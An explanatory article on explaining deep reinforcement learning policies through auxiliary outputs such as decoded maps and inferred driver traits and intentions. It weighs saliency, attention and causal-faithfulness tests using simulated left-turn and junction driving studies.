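# Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Auxiliary Intermediate Outputs

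## Why are neural policies hard to interpret, and what is an auxiliary output?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with thousands or millions of weights, which training adjusts gradually. These networks can play Atari games from raw pixels, control robots and drive simulated cars, often very well. But they output an action with no explanation, and the many numbers they compute between the observation and the action are unlabelled.

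Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the missing reasons for a policy's actions. The field is already large enough that Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. One approach is to make the network produce an auxiliary output, which is something readable besides its action, such as a prediction of what another driver intends. This is attractive because the same network produces both the readable output and the action. But auxiliary outputs are easy to overrate, because a network can produce a sensible prediction and still base its action on something else.

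### A left turn across traffic

A self-driving car is waiting at a junction to turn left across the oncoming lane. Ten times a second, it receives an observation consisting of its own speed, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the colour of the lights. It then takes an action, which for simplicity is either "go" or "wait". The function that turns observations into actions is the policy.

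After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, trained a simulated driver with a fairly typical reward. At every time step the agent loses 1 point for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, 0.2 for straying from its route and 0.1 for speeding. A further penalty grows towards 0.2 as the time to a collision shrinks from 1.5 seconds to zero. The agent gains 0.2 for making progress and 0.2 for a comfortable ride.

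The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards. Most algorithms discount the future: a reward that lies t steps ahead counts only γ^t times its value, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third. The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent expects if it takes this action now and follows its policy from then on. A classic algorithm, Q-learning, estimates it from experience. Whenever action a in state s has brought reward r and led to a new state s′, the algorithm makes the correction

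Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where α sets the size of the step and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Over many repetitions this rule spreads the cost of a crash backwards, from the moment of impact to the decisions that led there.

Suppose that going now is worth 10 if the oncoming driver yields and −100 if not, while waiting is worth 6 either way. If the chance of yielding is 99 per cent, the Q-value of going is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the car should go. At 95 per cent, the Q-value of going falls to 4.5, so the car should wait. Going is the better action only when the chance of yielding is above about 96 per cent.

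No sensor measures that probability, because the other driver's intention is hidden. This makes the problem partially observable. Signs of the intention can appear over time, such as light braking or a drift towards the kerb, so the network needs some record of the past, which is its memory state. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) writes the memory state as m. A learned function updates it with each new observation x, m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t), and a second learned function computes the policy from it, π_t = h(m_t). The memory state might consist of a few hundred numbers. Any estimate the network has of the other driver's intention must be in those numbers, but it may be spread across several of them, and nothing marks which ones.

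### Why a policy is harder to read than an image classifier

Image classifiers are also opaque, but someone who wants to know why one answered "dog" can at least look for the dog in the image. The car waited at the junction to avoid a crash that would have happened three seconds later. Because it waited, the crash never happened and doesn't appear in any image. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) gives this delay between a decision and its consequences as a main reason why explanation methods from supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) are not enough here: feedback need not follow every decision, and each decision has immediate, short-term and long-term consequences.

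The reward is also hard to interpret, because the learning algorithm receives only the total. Under the driving reward above, a step worth 0.2 may be a smooth halt without progress or a jerky move forward. Q-values are ambiguous in the same way, so 4.5 for "go" could reflect a small risk of disaster or just a slow, uncomfortable turn.

Neural policies are also hard to interpret because an agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't affect which image comes next. As Bekkemoen notes, the agent's observations are therefore not independent draws from one fixed distribution. A very cautious car, for example, will seldom be stranded halfway across the lane, so its network gets little training on that situation, and an engineer who studies its recordings will rarely see it either. Patterns in those recordings reflect both the policy's driving and the behavior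 of other traffic.

### What heatmaps and attention weights show

The most popular way to interpret neural policies has been the saliency map, a heatmap laid over the input image. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this for every patch. Another computes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Bright areas are where a change affects the output most.

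Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the conclusions researchers had drawn from such maps. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers and found that only three were accompanied by any further experiment. They then tested claims about two Atari games. In Breakout, where a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks, a well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel in the wall and aim for it. The heatmap was bright at the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the bright spot did not reappear as strongly at the tunnel's new position. In Amidar, a maze game, the heatmap was often as bright at the displayed score as at the player's figure. When the researchers falsified the score in four ways, the agent's results worsened by quite different amounts, yet the heatmaps hardly changed.

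These tests covered two old games and one type of agent, but the underlying difficulty is more general. Blurring a patch produces an image that the game could never show, and the network's response to it may mean little. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that no ground truth exists for the inner functioning of a deep network, so a heatmap can be plausible and wrong without anyone noticing. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program, to serve as a test object whose mechanism is completely known. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the heatmaps but sum saliency over whole objects, follow it through training and pair it with tests of behaviour, because saliency alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

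The driver of the left-turning car needs to know whether the network estimated that the oncoming vehicle would yield. Even a perfect heatmap could show only that the vehicle affects the action.

Attention weights looked more promising because they are part of the computation. In a network with attention, each layer mixes information from many input elements, and the weights set each element's share. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built attention into an Atari agent and presented its output as a direct view of the information behind each action. But Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed for language models that a very different set of weights can often yield practically the same prediction. In such cases, neither set of weights can be the reason for the prediction.

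Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, applied the test to driving in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed road users one at a time and recorded how much the planned speed or path changed. An object counted as relevant if removing it shifted the speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average, the level of the planner's own noise. On straight single-lane roads, attention identified the one relevant object 98.3 per cent of the time. At multi-lane intersections with two relevant objects, it identified fewer than half of them. In one scene, the weights were high for a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection but missed the one crossing the path of the ego vehicle, which the policy controls. False alarms were also common. Even with a strict attention threshold, only about a quarter of the objects singled out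 on straight single-lane roads were relevant, and about half at intersections. The relevance thresholds were high, so some of these false alarms may have had small real effects. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based driver, not from reward, but it used the same kind of attention mechanism as reinforcement learning agents.

Attention responds to training in sensible ways. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared agents that differed only in their reward. An agent rewarded for following its route placed 33.5 per cent of its attention on the route markers. The share was 16.4 per cent for an agent whose reward also included proximity, speed and comfort terms. Attention is therefore a useful check on what an agent has learned from its reward function, though the researchers deliberately leave open whether it explains any single decision.

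### Where a readable output can sit

An auxiliary output differs from a heatmap in that its designers choose its content. For the left turn, they can have the network predict the probability that the other driver yields, since the decision to turn depends on it. How well this prediction explains the decision depends first of all on the output's position in the network.

A side readout takes information from the network but never feeds into the choice of action. In a self-driving car, for example, a small extra layer reads the memory state and displays "oncoming driver yields: 0.97" to a passenger or an engineer. Removing this layer after training doesn't change how the car drives. Roy and colleagues, who call the readout a decoder, note that it shows that information is present in the memory state but doesn't show that the policy uses it. A probe, a small model that researchers train on a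 finished network's activations, has the same limitation.

A routed output, such as the estimate of 0.97, is fed back into the policy as an input, alongside the observation and the memory state. A different value could change the action, but it might not. All the information used to compute the estimate also reaches the policy by other paths, so the estimate is largely redundant, and Roy and colleagues warn that the network is not guaranteed to use it.

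In a concept bottleneck, the policy must compute its action only from a short list of named concepts, such as the chance of yielding, the gap in seconds and the state of the light. Roy and colleagues regard designs with such structured intermediate steps as faithful by construction. They also note that someone must know beforehand which concepts the task requires and supply data for them, and that the constraint can hurt performance. For example, if the list leaves out cyclists, the car cannot react to them.

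| Position | Can the output affect the action? | Can information bypass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Side readout | No | Yes, all of it |
| Routed output | Yes, if the policy has learned to use it | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | No, if the layer works as intended |

The "No" for side readouts applies only to the finished network. During training, learning to produce the readout can change the layers that compute the action.

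### Training two objectives in one network

The extra training objective behind an auxiliary output is an auxiliary task. In the simplest arrangement the designer adds its loss, a measure of error, to that of reinforcement learning:

L = L_RL + λ · L_aux

L_RL falls as the policy collects more reward, and L_aux falls as the auxiliary output gets closer to the truth, such as whether the other driver yielded. The factor λ sets the weight of L_aux.

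Usually the action and the auxiliary output share an encoder, the early layers that turn raw observations into internal features, but each has its own "head", a separate set of layers that produces it. Training computes a gradient for each loss, which is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. In the shared layers, the two gradients add up. A designer who wants the encoder to learn only from the reward can stop the auxiliary gradient before it reaches the encoder. The auxiliary head then learns to use the encoder's features without influencing them.

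A toy encoder with two weights shows how an auxiliary task can help or harm a policy. Suppose the gradient of L_RL is (2, 1) and each step is 0.01 times the combined gradient. Without an auxiliary task, reinforcement learning lowers L_RL by about 0.01 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.05 per step. Adding an auxiliary gradient of (1, 2) with λ = 1 makes the sum (3, 3), and L_RL falls by 0.01 × (2 × 3 + 1 × 3) = 0.09, almost twice as fast. If the auxiliary gradient is (−3, 1) instead, the sum is (−1, 2) and L_RL changes by 0.01 × (−2 + 2) = 0, so the policy stops improving. At λ = 2 the sum is (−4, 3), and the network's driving gets worse as its predictions improve, with L_RL rising by 0.05 per step.

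The two cases differ in the sign of the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The similarity is 0.8 for the helpful pair and about −0.7 for the harmful one. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, used it during training to judge whether an auxiliary loss was still helping the main task, in reinforcement learning among other settings. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, went further by modifying the conflicting gradients. When the cosine is negative, their method removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the example, (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1.5) and (−3, 1) becomes (−1, 2). Updating with their sum, (−0.5, 3.5), lowers both losses, L_RL by 0.025 and L_aux by 0.05.

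*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in practice. It gave a robot-arm policy an extra head that predicts, as a heatmap over the camera image, where the gripper will next make contact. Without the head, the policy succeeded in 93.1 per cent of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. When the head's gradient could flow into the shared layers, success dropped to 85.5 per cent, and on the tasks that depend most on understanding the instruction it fell from 90.6 to 62.0 per cent. When the gradient was stopped and a feature from the head was fed back into the policy, overall success rose to 96.2 per cent. The policy learned from demonstrations, each variant had a single training run, and the worst figure comes from a preliminary set-up, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than ten points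 between variants with the same auxiliary task.

### Better learning is not yet an explanation

Auxiliary tasks entered deep reinforcement learning mainly to help agents learn, rather than to explain their policies. In the best-known early case, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) trained agents to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes from a first-person colour view. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 for each piece of fruit scattered in the maze. Because such rewards are rare, the paper added two objectives that supply an error signal far more often. For depth prediction, the network used the colour image to estimate distances on a coarse 4 by 16 grid, sorting each cell into one of eight distance bands. For loop closure, it predicted whether the agent had returned to a place it had visited before. Training used a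 weighted sum of the gradients from all objectives.

The agent learned much faster when its memory layer also had to predict depth. In the large maze with a goal that moved between episodes, the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance, rose from 37.0 to 82.1. Depth prediction may not account for the whole increase, because the weaker agent was trained on clipped rewards, which made fruit and goals count the same. In the mazes with fixed goals, the agents matched an expert human player.

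Surprisingly, Mirowski and colleagues report that predicting depth helped their agent clearly more than receiving the depth image as an input. An and colleagues found a similar pattern ten years later, when giving their robot policy the true contact map lowered its success rate from 94.0 to 88.3 per cent. The benefit seems to come from the features that a network learns in order to make the prediction. Mirowski and colleagues make the same point when they write that they do not particularly care how good the depth predictions are. The predictions were not meant for people to read, and even an accurate depth map would not have explained why the agent made a particular turn.

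In the same experiments, the researchers trained a position decoder, a side readout with stopped gradients, to tell from the agent's internal activity where it was in the maze. In most mazes, the positions of higher-scoring agents were also easier to decode. A maze shaped like the letter I was an exception. A plain agent with memory scored 244 on average, and the decoder located the best such agent correctly 87.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the auxiliary tasks scored 266, but its decoder was correct only 68.5 per cent of the time. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that the better agent exploited the maze's symmetry. The same sequence of turns leads to opposite arms, so its policy would not need its exact position. The accuracy of a readout can therefore be a poor guide to how much the policy depends on the decoded information.

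### Correlational and causal faithfulness

An auxiliary output can describe the world accurately but misrepresent how the agent makes decisions, so an explanation should be judged by its faithfulness to the agent's decision process rather than its accuracy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that plausible explanations not grounded in that process may increase people's trust without justification. Roy and colleagues define two grades of faithfulness.

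Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour is consistent with the output's value. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the behaviour would be consistent with a new value if someone intervened to change only the output, from z to z′.

In the left-turn example, an engineer can measure the correlational kind from recordings by checking whether the car goes when the reported chance of yielding is above 96 per cent and waits when it is below. Even if it nearly always does, the report may play no part in the decision. The network might compute both the report and the action from the oncoming car's deceleration, along separate paths. To find out, the engineer overwrites a reported 0.99 with 0.90 and changes nothing else. By the earlier arithmetic, going is now worth 9 − 10 = −1 and waiting is worth 6, so a car that acts on its report must wait. If it goes anyway,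 the agreement in the recordings came from a common cause, such as the deceleration.

Only a routed output can pass this test, because a side readout has no path to the action, however well it correlates. An and colleagues ran a cruder version of the test by setting the signal from their extra head to zero in the finished policy. The result depended on the connection's strength at the start of training, a setting that no user would see. When the connection started at zero strength, success on long tasks hardly changed (from 82.6 to 83.2 per cent), which means that the policy had learned to do without the signal. When it started at random strength, success on the instruction-heavy tasks fell by 28 points in preliminary runs.

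Even the 28 points do not establish causal faithfulness. An and colleagues removed an internal feature of the head, not the readable heatmap, and did not replace it with another value. The full test would be to move the predicted contact point from the mug to the plate and check whether the gripper follows. Roy and colleagues designed a training method, causal self-talk, to make agents respond to this kind of change in their own reported beliefs. They consider such interventions most valuable in unfamiliar situations, where past agreement between an agent's reports and its behaviour is least reliable as a guide.

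## How can a driving policy report what it infers about traffic?

Some driving policies report where surrounding vehicles are, and others report whether a driver is likely to yield. One early design reports vehicle positions on a map.

### A map decoded from the memory state

In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) trained a policy to drive among 100 other vehicles through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car has a front camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all around it. The network receives each as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder compresses the history of these images into a memory state of 288 numbers, from which the policy computes its driving commands. A decoder turns the same memory state into a bird's-eye map that shows the road and lane markings,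 the planned route in blue, other road users as green boxes and the car as a red box.

During training, the simulator supplies the correct map at every step. The network learns to reproduce this map from the memory state, to reconstruct the camera and lidar images, and to predict its next memory state from the current one and the chosen action. The policy has a separate loss based on the reward. After training, the decoder draws the map without help from the simulator.

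Over 10,000 test frames, the decoded map differed from the true one by 0.032 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Chen and colleagues regard this as high accuracy, but averaging over pixels is a lenient test. If a car covers 30 of the map's 4,096 pixels, omitting it adds at most 0.007 to the error for that frame.

In one collision at an intersection, the decoded map left out the vehicle that the agent was about to hit. The vehicle was hardly visible in the camera image, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the low resolution was the cause. In another collision, a vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the map showed it entirely in its own lane, where nearly all vehicles had been during training. Such maps help an engineer because they suggest that the agent misperceived the scene and did not simply choose badly. They don't prove this, because the map is a side readout and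 the decoder may have dropped a vehicle that the memory state did record.

The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't show how the policy makes its decisions. The map also isn't the reason the policy drives well, since a version trained without it still did far better than standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which hardly learned to drive.

Decoded maps can also fail when the surroundings change. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a decoder pretrained on nuScenes, a dataset recorded on real roads, produced poor maps in CARLA until further training adapted the network to the simulator. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) divides the model's memory state into one part for the ego vehicle and another for traffic, then splits the traffic part by whether it is relevant to the ego vehicle.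 This should make the model easier to interpret, but knowing that an approaching car is relevant does not reveal whether its driver intends to yield.

### Inferring whether a driver will yield

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies driving when the car can't directly observe whether other drivers will yield. The simulated car has to turn right at a T-junction and merge into the far lane of a busy road with no lights or stop signs. Half of the other drivers are conservative and yield if the car moves in front of them, while the rest are aggressive and don't.

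How closely a driver follows the car ahead is the only early clue to whether that driver is conservative or aggressive. When they notice the ego vehicle, conservative drivers shrink the gap to the car ahead to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive drivers shrink it to between 0.4 and 0.7. Two thirds of all gaps therefore fall between 0.5 and 0.7, where a single gap gives no information about the driver. An agent that learns from rewards alone has to discover this faint clue from its successes and crashes.

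Ma and colleagues added a second network, trained on labels from the simulator to infer each driver's trait. The policy receives the inferred traits as inputs, which makes them a routed output. In relative terms, the success rate rose by 140 per cent when both networks were recurrent, and by 70 per cent when both were graph networks, which also model how vehicles influence each other. The final success rates were only about 20 per cent, so the policies without the second network must have succeeded in roughly 8 and 12 per cent of cases. A recurrent policy combined with a graph network for the inference reached 30 per cent. Most failures happened because the traffic was so dense that the car never found a safe gap and kept waiting, not because it crashed.

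### Four kinds of simulated driver

*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to a harder scene and to intentions as well as traits. The ego vehicle waits at a stop sign and must turn left onto a road whose traffic does not have to stop. Pedestrians, who always have the right of way, also cross the roads.

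At the start of each episode, the simulator makes each driver aggressive or conservative with equal probability. It then draws the driver's intention. A conservative driver intends to yield with probability 0.9 and an aggressive one with probability 0.1. The four combinations differ slightly in how they drive:

| Driver | Share of drivers | Desired speed | Minimum distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
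| Aggressive, won't yield | 45% | about 9.0 m/s | 4.5–7.5 m |
| Aggressive, will yield | 5% | about 8.8 m/s | 4.8–7.8 m |
| Conservative, won't yield | 5% | about 8.6 m/s | 5.7–8.7 m |
| Conservative, will yield | 45% | about 8.4 m/s | 6.0–9.0 m |

Inferring a driver's intention as well as their trait can change the decision. In the left-turn example, the car should go only if the chance that the other driver will yield is above about 96 per cent. Even if the car is certain that the driver is conservative, that chance is only 90 per cent, so it should still wait.

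The simulated cars follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers accelerate and brake behind one another:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v\*)^δ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v\* its desired speed and s its distance to the car ahead. The exponent δ sets how acceleration decreases near the desired speed. The distance the driver wants to keep, s\*, depends on the minimum distance s₀, a time gap T of 1.5 seconds and the speed Δv at which the car is approaching the one ahead. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration (3 m/s²) and the comfortable braking rate (2 m/s²). To make a driver yield, the simulator places an invisible stationary car at the point of conflict, and the same formula brings the driver to a stop.

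The formula also shows how subtle the clues are. At a steady 8 m/s, a driver wants a gap of s₀ + 12 metres. With s₀ in the middle of each type's range, the gap is 18 metres for an aggressive driver who won't yield and 19.5 metres for a conservative one who will. The ego vehicle has to tell them apart by differences of about 1.5 metres in spacing and 0.6 m/s in speed.

Ten times a second, the ego vehicle observes the positions and velocities of all road users, with a little noise, and chooses a target speed of 0 (stop), 1 (creep) or 4.5 m/s (go). A simple controller follows a fixed path at that speed, and an emergency brake intervenes if anything comes too close. The reward is 2 for completing the turn and −2 for a collision, plus 0.01 × (speed / 4.5) at each step. This speed bonus is about 0.02 per metre however fast the car drives, so the incentive to drive fast must come mostly from the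 discounting of later rewards and the time limit.

### From observed movements to a reported intention

The network that infers traits and intentions begins with a three-layer encoder. A recurrent layer reads each road user's movements step by step and keeps a running summary. A graph layer then treats the road users as linked points and uses learned weights to add information from the others to each road user's summary. The links have a direction because a car affects the one behind it much more than the one in front. Another recurrent layer tracks how these relations change over time.

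The graph layer matters because drivers react to each other. Without it, a car that slows for a pedestrian could seem to have a cautious driver. When Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with a recurrent network that handled each road user separately, both the inferences and the driving became much worse.

A small final network turns the result for each vehicle into two probabilities, one for the driver's trait and one for the intention. It learns from the simulator's labels by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. If it reports a 97 per cent chance of yielding, the loss is −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03 when the driver intends to yield and −ln 0.03 ≈ 3.5 when the driver does not. The average loss is lowest when the reported probabilities match the true frequencies, so training discourages overconfidence. Li and colleagues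 measured how often the inferred labels were right, which does not show whether labels given a 90 per cent probability are correct nine times out of ten.

### Five ways to connect the inference to the policy

Li and colleagues compared five designs. In every finished system, the policy receives the inferred traits and intentions alongside the raw observations. The designs differ in how training works:

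| Configuration | Encoder for policy and inference | Traits and intentions the policy receives in training | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Separate | True | Separate |
| (b) | Shared | True | Separate |
| (c) | Separate | Inferred | Separate |
| (d) | Shared | Inferred | Separate |
| (e) | Shared | True | Joint (weighted sum) |

All five configurations did better than the base policy, which had no inference network. Configuration (a) did best, raising the average completion rate by 76.9 per cent. The completion rate is the share of episodes in which the car finished its turn within 25 seconds and without a collision. The increase is probably relative, like those Ma and colleagues had reported for their T-junction. If so, the base policy completed at most 57 per cent of its turns, since a 76.9 per cent increase on any higher rate would exceed 100 per cent.

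The researchers trained each design three times with different random seeds and tested it in 1,000 scenarios, enough to estimate one trained policy's completion rate to within about three percentage points. But results can vary widely between reinforcement learning runs, and three runs is a small sample. This matters little for the gap between (a) and the base policy, which is large, but it makes small differences among the five designs less certain.

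Configuration (a) succeeded partly because it uses separate encoders. Li and colleagues explain that the policy needs features centred on its own car, while the inference network needs to capture the relations around every other vehicle. Both tasks performed worse with a shared encoder. Configuration (e), which also adds the losses together, was only slightly better than the base policy. It inferred traits and intentions much less accurately than the other designs, which is consistent with the gradient interference that a joint loss can cause.

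Training the policy on true labels also helped. Configuration (c) differs from (a) only in that its policy trains on inferred traits and intentions instead of true ones. Its final inferences were about as accurate, but it completed fewer turns. Early in training the inferences are often wrong, so turning in front of a driver labeled "will yield" sometimes works and sometimes causes a crash. With true labels, the policy can learn much sooner when to go.

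Training on true labels should also make the policy depend more on this input. Roy and colleagues warned that a network may ignore a routed output because it can get the same information elsewhere. This applies to (c), where the inferred intention is computed from the observations. But the observations don't fully reveal the true intention, such as whether a driver who keeps an average distance will yield, so in (a) a policy that ignored this input during training would earn less reward.

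### When the policy never sees a wrong label

The drawback of (a) is that its policy never experiences a mistaken inference during training. In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on true traits at a T-junction and combined it with a classifier that was right 96 per cent of the time. The policy worked well when given true traits, but succeeded much less often when given the classifier's inferences. Mistaking one aggressive driver for a conservative one can be enough to cause a crash, and if errors are independent, such a classifier gets all of ten drivers right only about 66 per cent of the time.

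When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on inferred traits instead, its success rate was on average within 2 per cent of that of a policy given the true traits. This seems to contradict the finding that (a) beats (c), but Liu and colleagues froze their inference network after training it, so the policy could adapt to its errors. In (c), the inference network was still changing while the policy learned from it. The classifier that failed in their experiment was also trained beforehand, whereas in (a) the inference network learns alongside the policy, from the situations that the policy's own driving produces. A sensible compromise might be to train the policy first on true labels and then on the outputs of a frozen inference network.

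Configuration (a) has a further mismatch between training and use, because true labels are all or nothing, whereas the inference network outputs probabilities. *Toward Trustworthy Interactive Autonomy with Relational Reasoning* (Li, 2023), a poster about the same research, gives sixteen examples of the inferred probability that a driver is conservative. Eight lie between 0.81 and 0.97, and eight between 0.35 and 0.49. If the policy receives a value such as 0.49 directly, it has to act on an input that never occurred in training. Rounding the value to "aggressive" avoids this problem, but the policy then receives a nearly even probability as a certainty.

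Li and colleagues added trajectory prediction and interaction scores in their full system, but its mistakes still caused collisions. Most resulted from wrong inferences about drivers or inaccurate predictions of their paths.

### What happens when someone changes the inferred trait

Li and colleagues also tested whether the finished policy uses the inferred states. In one test, they relabeled drivers inferred to be conservative as aggressive, each with a probability of 0.5. The car then had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often, because it tended to wait for drivers originally inferred to be conservative. Relabeling aggressive drivers as conservative with the same probability led to more collisions and slightly fewer timeouts. The policy did best with the original inferences.

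This is good evidence that the policy acts on the reported states, and in the direction their names suggest. The test is more informative than the one by An and colleagues, who set an internal feature of their robot policy to zero, because here the researchers replaced one meaningful value with another and could predict how a policy that used it would act.

But the results are averages over many episodes, so they don't show how much the reported state explains any single decision. The policy also receives every vehicle's past movements as input and has its own recurrent memory. It could use these to form a second, hidden estimate of whether a driver will yield. Suppose the reported chance of yielding is 99 per cent, the hidden estimate is 80 per cent, and the policy acts on their average of 89.5 per cent. In the left-turn example it would wait, although anyone reading the display would expect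 it to go. It would still pass both tests, because raising or lowering the reported number also raises or lowers the average.

In a more precise test, researchers would overwrite one driver's reported state in a single frozen scene, then repeat this across many scenes to count the decisions that depend on the report. They could also keep the report fixed and replace the driver's past movements with those of a driver of the other type, leaving the present position and speed unchanged. If the action changed, the policy would be using a judgement about the driver that bypasses the report. Some use of the raw observations is harmless, because the policy should react directly to positions and speeds.

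### Real drivers don't come with labels

Li and colleagues name the gap between simulation and real traffic as the limitation of their work. Their simulator assigns each driver one of two types and also supplies the labels, so success shows that a network can recover categories that programmers have defined. Real drivers differ by degree, and the same person may drive patiently one day and aggressively the next. Liu and colleagues expect hand-made labels to be noisy and inconsistent, because individuals and cultures define traits such as aggressiveness differently.

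A recording can provide a label for a driver's intention to yield, but only if another car tried to go first. When the ego vehicle waits, the recording doesn't show whether the oncoming driver would have let it through. A cautious policy therefore gathers few labels for the encounters it avoids.

Liu and colleagues showed one way to infer drivers' traits without trait labels. Their encoder compresses a car's trajectory into two numbers, and a decoder has to reconstruct the whole trajectory from them. Because the decoder receives the same two numbers at every time step, they tend to capture whatever stays constant about the driver. They used about 696,000 simulated trajectories. A linear classifier given only the two numbers could then distinguish aggressive from conservative drivers with 98 per cent accuracy. The accuracy was 60 per cent with an earlier method, which relates each action only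 to the current situation.

The simulated drivers in this experiment were fairly easy to distinguish because their following distances did not overlap, with aggressive drivers keeping 0.3 to 0.5 metres and conservative ones 0.5 to 0.7. The two inferred numbers are unnamed and also reflect other things, such as average speed. The policy did not need labels, but the researchers needed them to find out which region corresponds to aggressive driving.

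Much of the work since 2025 obtains its categories by grouping similar drivers. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) uses k-means, an algorithm that groups similar motion patterns, to sort drivers into aggressive, normal and conservative. A classifier then learns to recognise these groups in real time, and the car uses its probabilities to predict intentions and then make decisions. The system is similar to that of Li and colleagues, but it finds its groups in data instead of using the simulator's labels. *HAD-Gen* (2025) also groups trajectories by driving style, then estimates the reward function that the drivers in each group seem to be maximising, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) learns a set of distinct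 styles from unlabelled recordings of human driving so that a policy can imitate them.

Grouping drivers automatically saves labelling work but still requires human judgement. K-means set to find three groups will produce three, whether or not drivers fall into three kinds, and a person has to name them. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) describes manual labels as accurate but laborious, and fixed rules as quick but poor at adapting. Its own procedure begins with a rule that detects aggressive driving from thresholds on speed and time to collision. Such labels are consistent, but they mostly repeat what the sensors measure and give little information about whether the driver will yield.

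Other researchers have replaced the categories with continuous scales. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes each driver by an angle, the social value orientation, which represents how the driver weighs their own benefit against that of others. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the angle that best explains the driver's observed path, then uses that angle to predict where the vehicle will go. *CHARMS* (2025) adds a second scale for the balance between safety and efficiency, and fine-tunes its policy on HighD, a dataset of real highway trajectories. Such scales can describe gradual differences that two categories miss, but they are harder to interpret, and an angle of 40 degrees is less useful to a passenger than the phrase "will probably yield".

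A learned style may also describe the road more than the driver, since nearly everyone drives cautiously on a narrow street. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) notes that earlier studies usually evaluate whether such representations improve control or prediction, and seldom whether they identify who is acting. It tests identification on motor racing data, with the Monaco Grand Prix as the unfamiliar condition and other tracks as the familiar ones. Any system that reports the traits of real drivers would need a similar test, because a trait inferred on one road is useful only if it holds on other roads.

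Meanwhile, the argument that policies need explicit inference to drive well has weakened. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained policies by having them drive among copies of themselves in real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. With only a partial view of their surroundings, the agents reached their goals in 99.8 per cent of cases across 10,000 unseen scenes and collided in 0.4 per cent. This suggests that large-scale training can achieve much of what labelled traits did for the small networks of 2020 and 2023. It doesn't show that inferring intentions has become unnecessary, because copies of one policy are easier to anticipate than a mixture of human drivers. Today, the stronger reason for a policy to report these traits is that people can read them.

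If a policy already drives well without such reports, researchers can try to extract them after training. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to read the ego vehicle's plans and predictions about surrounding vehicles from driving networks, and relates errors in those predictions to the planning. Researchers need labels only to train the probes. But to test whether the policy used a prediction, they have to alter the network's activations.

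## How does an interaction score measure influence between road users?

An interaction score estimates how much the ego vehicle affects another road user's path. Li and colleagues, who call it the "interactivity score", had their left-turning car produce one for each road user as an auxiliary output, alongside the inferred traits and intentions. They added it because a driver's willingness to yield matters only if the ego vehicle can still change what that driver does. A conservative driver who has stopped for a pedestrian will stay put whether or not the ego vehicle turns, and a driver already halfway through the junction can no longer give way.

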